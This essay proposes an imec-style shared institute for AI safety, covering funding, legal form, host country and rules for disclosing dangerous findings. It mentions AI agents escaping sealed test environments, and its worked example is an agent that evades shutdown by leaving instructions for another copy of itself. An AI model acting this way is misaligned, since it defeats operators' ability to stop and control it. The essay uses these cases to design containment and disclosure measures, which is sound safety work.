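OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned it down, as thezvi notes. Nobody could buy imec vzw this way, because it has no shareholders. A founder who wants rivals to build their safety work around one institute should give it a legal form that also prevents anyone from buying it.

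### What exists and what is missing

The existing bodies cover some of what imec does for chipmakers, but they do it separately:

| What an imec-style host does | Who does something similar for AI safety | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Brings rivals together around common problems | Frontier Model Forum | A host that does not belong to the rivals |
| Tests different companies' products by the same method | The two government institutes, MLCommons and METR | Regular tests of unreleased models from every leading company |
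| Works inside several companies without competing with them | METR | Equal access at each, and enough people |
| Shares general findings while protecting each company's secrets | Frontier Model Forum, in part | Rules for findings that an evaluator makes |
| Provides expensive equipment that all partners use | Apparently nobody | A secure laboratory with its own computing power |
| Lets rivals' employees work together for months | Apparently nobody | Residents from several AI companies on one project |
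| Pays for early research before companies want it | AI Safety Fund and private donors, in part | Steady public money tied to a common facility |

The largest gap is in equipment. The evaluators go to the companies, and at OpenAI they work in a secure environment that the company provides. This is sensible because it keeps unreleased models inside the company, and a copy could be worth billions to a thief. But a test environment at OpenAI is of no use to Google, and each company may have to discover for itself how agents break out of test environments.

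Some of that equipment would be less sensitive than the models. Companies could use openly available models to study escapes together, in environments they all helped design, and then apply the lessons to their own systems in-house. Chipmakers already work this way at imec.

The science of testing also needs that kind of common work. Good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, and predicting behavior gets harder when many agents act together. Every developer has this problem, and they could share a better testing method without revealing how they build their models. The AI Safety Fund can pay scattered researchers to study the problem, and METR can study it at one company at a time. No existing body appears to bring the companies' own engineers into one laboratory to work on it.

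## How an imec-style institute for AI safety would have to be built

Most proposals for a shared AI safety laboratory are modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. None of the prominent ones seems to build on imec or Sematech, and the closest any of them comes to imec is an entry in a list of legal forms.

### What people have proposed so far

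The label "CERN for AI" covers very different plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train the most advanced models, from a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control them. The European Commission's science advisers use the label for a computing facility for academics. Science|Business reports that critics find the advisers' plan too narrow, too spread out across Europe and lacking a concrete budget.

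*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a version devoted to safety, the AI Safety Project. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and get access to models through agreements with the leading developers. The argument for it is that companies tend to spend too little on safety because it is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for it. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone. Members could own other valuable inventions collectively or license them cheaply, which would give them a reason to join.

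The same paper raises two serious objections to its own plan. Researchers with deep access to a model could copy it or learn enough to rebuild it, so companies may refuse to grant that access. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the dangerous systems. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that leading companies might do less safety research of their own once a shared project existed.

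*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a much larger institution. It would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It would build its own general-purpose models and reserve at least a quarter of its resources for basic research into making AI reliable. Governments would control it, and companies would only advise.

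Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned a comparison of six legal models, including imec's. They preferred a Joint Undertaking, an EU form for partnerships between governments and companies that can take money from both. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, started work in this form only ten months after it was proposed. They explain why they rejected an intergovernmental treaty and the form of the European Research Council, but not why they didn't choose imec's. It was probably because they wanted several states to govern the institute together, and a Flemish association offers no obvious way to do that.

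*A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI would be one more laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders, which would do little for safety. It holds that the world lacks enforcement more than research, so it calls for international red lines first and then an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Miles Brundage, a supporter of the idea and formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, wrote that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and states (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

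The point about enforcement applies to a company that knows of a danger and ignores it, since no laboratory can fix that. It is weaker where companies do not know how to contain their own agents, and in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments that were supposed to be sealed. An imec-style institute would come closer to meeting Brundage's concern than a CERN for AI would, because it would train no frontier models and each company would join only the programs it wanted.

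### A facility that companies cannot build alone

Imec attracts chipmakers with a pilot line that few of them could fully use on their own, but AI companies already have more computing power than a non-profit could buy. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that buying and connecting about 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips cost €400 million in early 2025, or €80,000 per chip. Companies such as OpenAI were then building clusters of more than 100,000 chips, which would cost more than €8 billion at that price.

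A shared institute should therefore offer a place to test rival developers' agents together, which no developer has. A bank may run agents from two developers on one network, and neither developer can test that combination properly without the other's unreleased models. Imec does something similar when it tests one supplier's photoresist with another's etching machine. The institute could also keep a stock of test questions that no company has seen, and maintain sealed environments that engineers from all the partners check for ways out.

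Most of this work does not require a company to hand over its newest model:

| Work | Access it needs | Where the model stays |
|---|---|---|
| Building test environments and trying to break out of them | Openly available models | At the institute |
| Testing how agents behave, alone and together | Sending inputs and reading outputs | With its developer |
| Studying what happens inside a model | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its design | With its developer, or at the institute if the model is an older one |

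*International Institutions for Advanced AI* makes much the same division. It notes that researchers can develop tests through remote access, while those who study a model's inner workings need its weights but may not need the latest model.

Under remote access, the developer runs the model and could supply a better-behaved version than the one it sells. The contract should therefore let the institute compare the version it tested with the public one after release.

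Governments could also encourage companies to join by making chip sales conditional on membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for taking part in international AI institutions. This condition would probably bring in a reluctant company. But imec learns which programs are useful from what companies choose to pay for, and an institute with compulsory members would lose that information.

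### Which country should host it

Imec benefited from being in a country without a large chipmaker. The best-known AI developers are American, so an institute in the United States would be in the same country as several national champions. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Canada and Switzerland among the founders of the institution they propose. London, Toronto and Zurich are major centres of AI work, and Britain and Canada already have government safety institutes.

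Britain looks like the strongest candidate. Its institute already tests some unreleased models, and researchers in London could work remotely on models that stay in American data centres. But the United States could forbid that access, much as its export rules led imec to leave China.

Petropoulos and colleagues doubt that such a body can be above politics. They would put government representatives on the board openly, because a "politically neutral face" would leave room for hidden influence. Governments will take an interest in a laboratory that studies AI systems able to hack. But an American company is unlikely to show its newest model to a board of foreign governments that are trying to build a competitor. Imec's arrangement, which gives the government a voice but not control, would suit an AI institute better. The institute should also publish the requests it receives from governments,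 as far as the law allows.

An institute that depends on American models could not in practice admit Chinese developers as full partners, and its founders should say so from the start. It could still publish its methods for containing agents, which Chinese developers could use.

### Who pays, and what one departure costs

Suppose the institute costs €200 million a year. Its 2,500 chips, at €80,000 each, would cost €50 million a year when spread over the four years that such chips last on average. Its 300 people would cost €120 million, at €400,000 each including overheads, and electricity, buildings and security would cost the remaining €30 million. These figures are invented, but they give an idea of the scale.

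Suppose also that companies pay 75 percent of the budget, as they did at imec in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If five developers split the companies' €150 million equally, each pays €30 million, and one departure removes 15 percent of the budget.

Imec has more than 600 partners, so losing any one of them would usually do it little harm. If they all paid the same, each would supply about an eighth of one percent of imec's income, though its core partners pay far more than that.

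With a public share *g* and *n* companies that pay equally, one departure removes

**(1 − g) / n**

of the budget:

| Public share | 5 companies | 10 companies | 30 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |

If the institute can absorb a loss of 5 percent of its budget without closing a program, five companies should together pay no more than a quarter of that budget. Imec began near the bottom of this table. Leten and colleagues report that public grants supplied more than 90 percent of its operating revenue when it was founded.

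A departure also puts pressure on the companies that stay. If the remaining four had to replace the missing €30 million, each would pay €37.5 million instead of €30 million. After a second departure, the remaining three would each pay €50 million.

Public money creates a similar risk if it all comes from one government, as Natcast's closure showed. An institute funded by three governments and five companies would be safer if each government paid 20 percent of the budget and each company paid 8 percent. Equal shares of 12.5 percent would minimize the largest loss from any one funder leaving, but a company has more reason than a government to threaten to leave over a test result it dislikes.

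The institute could also charge companies that use AI agents, such as banks and software firms. If 100 of them paid €400,000 each, they would cover 20 percent of the budget. If governments paid half, the five developers would need to pay only €12 million each, and losing one would cut the budget by 6 percent. More than 100 technology companies and other organisations belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is working on a system for reporting AI incidents, so they seem interested, though it is less certain that they would pay for research.

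Long commitments would also help. Sematech required members to give two years' notice before leaving, and CERN's member states commit for at least seven years, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. Under a two-year notice rule, a developer that paid €12 million a year would still owe €24 million after giving notice.

If a developer leaves, the institute loses access to that developer's unreleased models, a fifth of what it was set up to study, however much governments pay. Only a law or a condition in government contracts could preserve that access.

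### What imec's contracts would do with a dangerous finding

The institute could use separate contracts, as imec does, so that a company could join the work on test environments but not the work on models' inner workings. With only five close rivals involved, published standard terms would matter even more than at imec. Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an American antitrust case may deter developers even from beneficial joint testing. A lawsuit already accuses four of them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

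Imec's four classes of results cause more trouble. Suppose companies A to E run their agents in a shared test environment, a sealed copy of an office network. The institute's staff and two residents from A notice that A's agent sometimes carries on after an operator has shut it down, because it has left instructions for another copy of itself. This happens in 12 of 400 runs, or 3 percent. A already sells the model. If its customers shut down such agents 10,000 times a day under similar conditions, about 300 shutdowns a day would fail.

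| Class | Result | Who gets it under imec's rules |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The institute's staff build a detector for agents that survive a shutdown | The institute owns it, and partners whose contracts cover it may use it |
| R1 | Residents from A and B help to show that agents survive more often if their training rewarded only finished tasks | All partners whose contracts cover it |
| R1* | The failure in A's agent, with its rate and its trigger | The institute and A, which can have its competitors shut out |
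| R2 | A correction for A's model, which A pays for | A alone |

The R1* rule did little harm in imec's low-K program, because an equipment maker's rivals were in no danger if they never learned how well its material insulated. In an AI safety institute, A could keep the failure secret while B, C, D and E sell agents that may have the same flaw. If each of the four has a 30 percent chance of having the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

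The detector would let the others check their own agents, but without a warning they would have no reason to hurry. R2 makes matters worse, because even the institute could not use the correction.

A founder could change the rule in several ways. The table assumes that a notice takes 3 days and that delayed disclosure means 90 days:

| Rule | Who learns of the flaw, and when | Total days that the four rivals go without a warning | Main weakness |
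|---|---|---|---|
| R1* as at imec | Only A and the institute | No limit | The flaw may spread unseen |
| Mandatory notice | All partners within 3 days | 12 | A may stop bringing its newest models |
| Delayed disclosure | All partners after 90 days | 360 | Rivals and customers stay exposed meanwhile |
| Report to a regulator | The regulator within 3 days, and rivals if it tells them | Depends on the regulator | The regulator may lack the power or the staff to act |

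A mandatory notice would describe the behaviour and how to test for it, but leave out A's name, the failure rate and the trigger. With five partners, this gives A only limited cover, because B knows the flaw did not come from its own agent and has a one in four chance of identifying A even by guessing at random. The industry is discussing short deadlines of this kind. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed an exchange for AI incidents whose members would share information within set times, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

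Delayed disclosure resembles a common practice in software security, where a researcher gives the manufacturer time to repair a fault before publishing it. The delay suits a flaw that only one company can have and that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, but it works badly here because the other developers also need to make repairs.

A regulator could compare reports from all the companies and order a repair, if the law gave it that power. One proposed framework would require the US institute, CAISI, to evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Reporting a flaw to such a body would not by itself protect anyone. A government might also prefer to keep a flaw secret so that its own hackers could use it.

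The best arrangement is probably to send all partners the notice within 72 hours and to share technical details that would help an attacker only after 90 days. If the model was already in use, as A's is, the regulator would get the full finding at once and A would have to warn its customers. R1* would still protect ordinary test scores and anything about how A builds its models, but it would never protect information about a danger to other people.

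The institute's contracts would need to define such a danger in advance, and a panel with no members from the paying companies would have to decide within a day whether a finding qualifies. The duty to report should continue after a company leaves, or A could escape it by resigning. A could own the correction to its own model, but the institute should be free to teach the other companies any general method behind it. The full finding should also go to A's board. Under the White House accord of September 2026, as the Center for AI Safety describes it, each company is to have an independent board committee that receives outside assessors' reports. The accord is voluntary, so the institute's contract should require the same.

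Company A would have some reason to accept these terms. If the institute finds serious flaws equally often at all five companies, each company receives four warnings for every one that it gives. A company that expects to have more flaws than its rivals would expect fewer warnings in return for each one it gives. It may therefore decline to join voluntarily, even though its flaws are the ones the other companies most need to hear about.

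### Who would work there

Imec's residents carry knowledge back to their employers, and an AI institute would need residents even more. Few people understand how to test the newest models, and most of them work for the companies that build those models. If the institute hired them away, safety work at those companies could suffer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests joint appointments, which would let researchers keep their company posts while working for the shared project.

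A resident could spend a year at the institute, returning to their employer one day a week. If the five developers each sent 12 people, residents would make up 20 percent of a staff of 300, close to the 24 percent in imec's 3D program. Residents could help build test environments and study general problems, but they should not grade a competitor's model.

Pay could make it hard for the institute to hire its own staff. EuroHPC recruited only 21 additional people, which brought it to 36, and said this was partly because the specialists it needed were hard to find. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want their institution to be free to set competitive salaries. This would be easier for a private non-profit like imec than for a government agency, though a public funder might object to matching AI companies' salaries.

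### Where AI safety differs from chip research

A better chip process earns money for the company that uses it, while much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who never bought it. Suppose a method for containing agents costs €20 million to develop and would save each of five developers €6 million in losses from accidents. None would pay for it alone, but together they would save €30 million and could share the cost. If it saved each only €3 million, their savings would total €15 million, and governments would have to pay at least the other €5 million.

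Companies sometimes pay for research that anyone may use. Leten and colleagues mention the Structural Genomics Consortium, in which drug companies, universities and charities determine the structures of proteins that matter for human health and put the results in an open databank. Drug companies can still earn money from the medicines they develop using those results. AI developers might likewise pay for open research on containing agents, since they compete mainly on what their agents can do.

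An institute that tests its funders' products also has an auditor's conflict of interest. Imec measures its partners' machines too, but it can keep a poor result private without endangering anyone. An AI institute that found a serious flaw would have to either report a company that paid 15 percent of its budget or decide that the flaw was not serious. That pressure could affect even honest researchers' judgment in borderline cases.

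The simplest remedy is for the institute to develop tests and environments and for another body to use them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are considering a self-regulatory standards body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Such a body would be a weaker choice, because the industry would again be judging itself. Even with a separate assessor, the institute would sometimes find dangers by accident, so it would still need the duty to report and a low share of company money.

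Safety research can also make AI systems more capable. An environment that tests whether an agent stays within its limits during a week-long task can also be used to train agents for week-long tasks, and a good test of hacking ability can be used to train models to hack. This side effect could attract companies, because it gives them a private return that pure safety work lacks. But an institute that relied on it to attract them would speed up the development of the systems it was meant to make safer.

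The contracts could allow partners to use shared environments for testing but not for training. That would be hard to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell what a company trained a model on. Some results should therefore never leave the institute. Petropoulos and colleagues would put sensitive programs, such as those on hacking, in a higher security tier with in-house teams and very little outside collaboration. This protects the results better but gives the partners less for their money.

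An AI safety institute would also have to start programs sooner than imec, which spent three years preparing its 3D program. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observed in 2023 that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated. If a developer releases a major model every six months, six would come out while an institute spent three years preparing a program.

The institute could study problems that outlast any one model, such as how to seal a test environment or how to detect when an agent is hiding something. Standing contracts should give it access to each new model without fresh negotiations. Programs could run for six to twelve months and end unless enough partners renewed them. Public money would have to pay for the preparation, because a problem may become urgent before five companies can agree on who should study it. Some findings will still become outdated,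 so the institute would need to repeat important tests on new models, which imec seldom has to do with a finished chip process.

Security rules may also keep out many of the people the institute needs. Imec employs people from over 100 countries. A laboratory with access to unreleased models would face stricter security demands, and the United States might allow only citizens of certain countries to access the weights of American models. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that their institution must avoid the nationality requirements that EuroHPC imposed, but they also expect that widespread security clearances may become necessary as AI grows more capable.

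Separate areas would solve part of the problem. Anyone who passed ordinary checks could work with openly available models, while people with clearance worked on unreleased ones. The institute could put as much of its research as possible in the open area and publish the reasons for each restriction. But foreign researchers who could never see the unreleased models would have less reason to come, and the companies would have less reason to send them.
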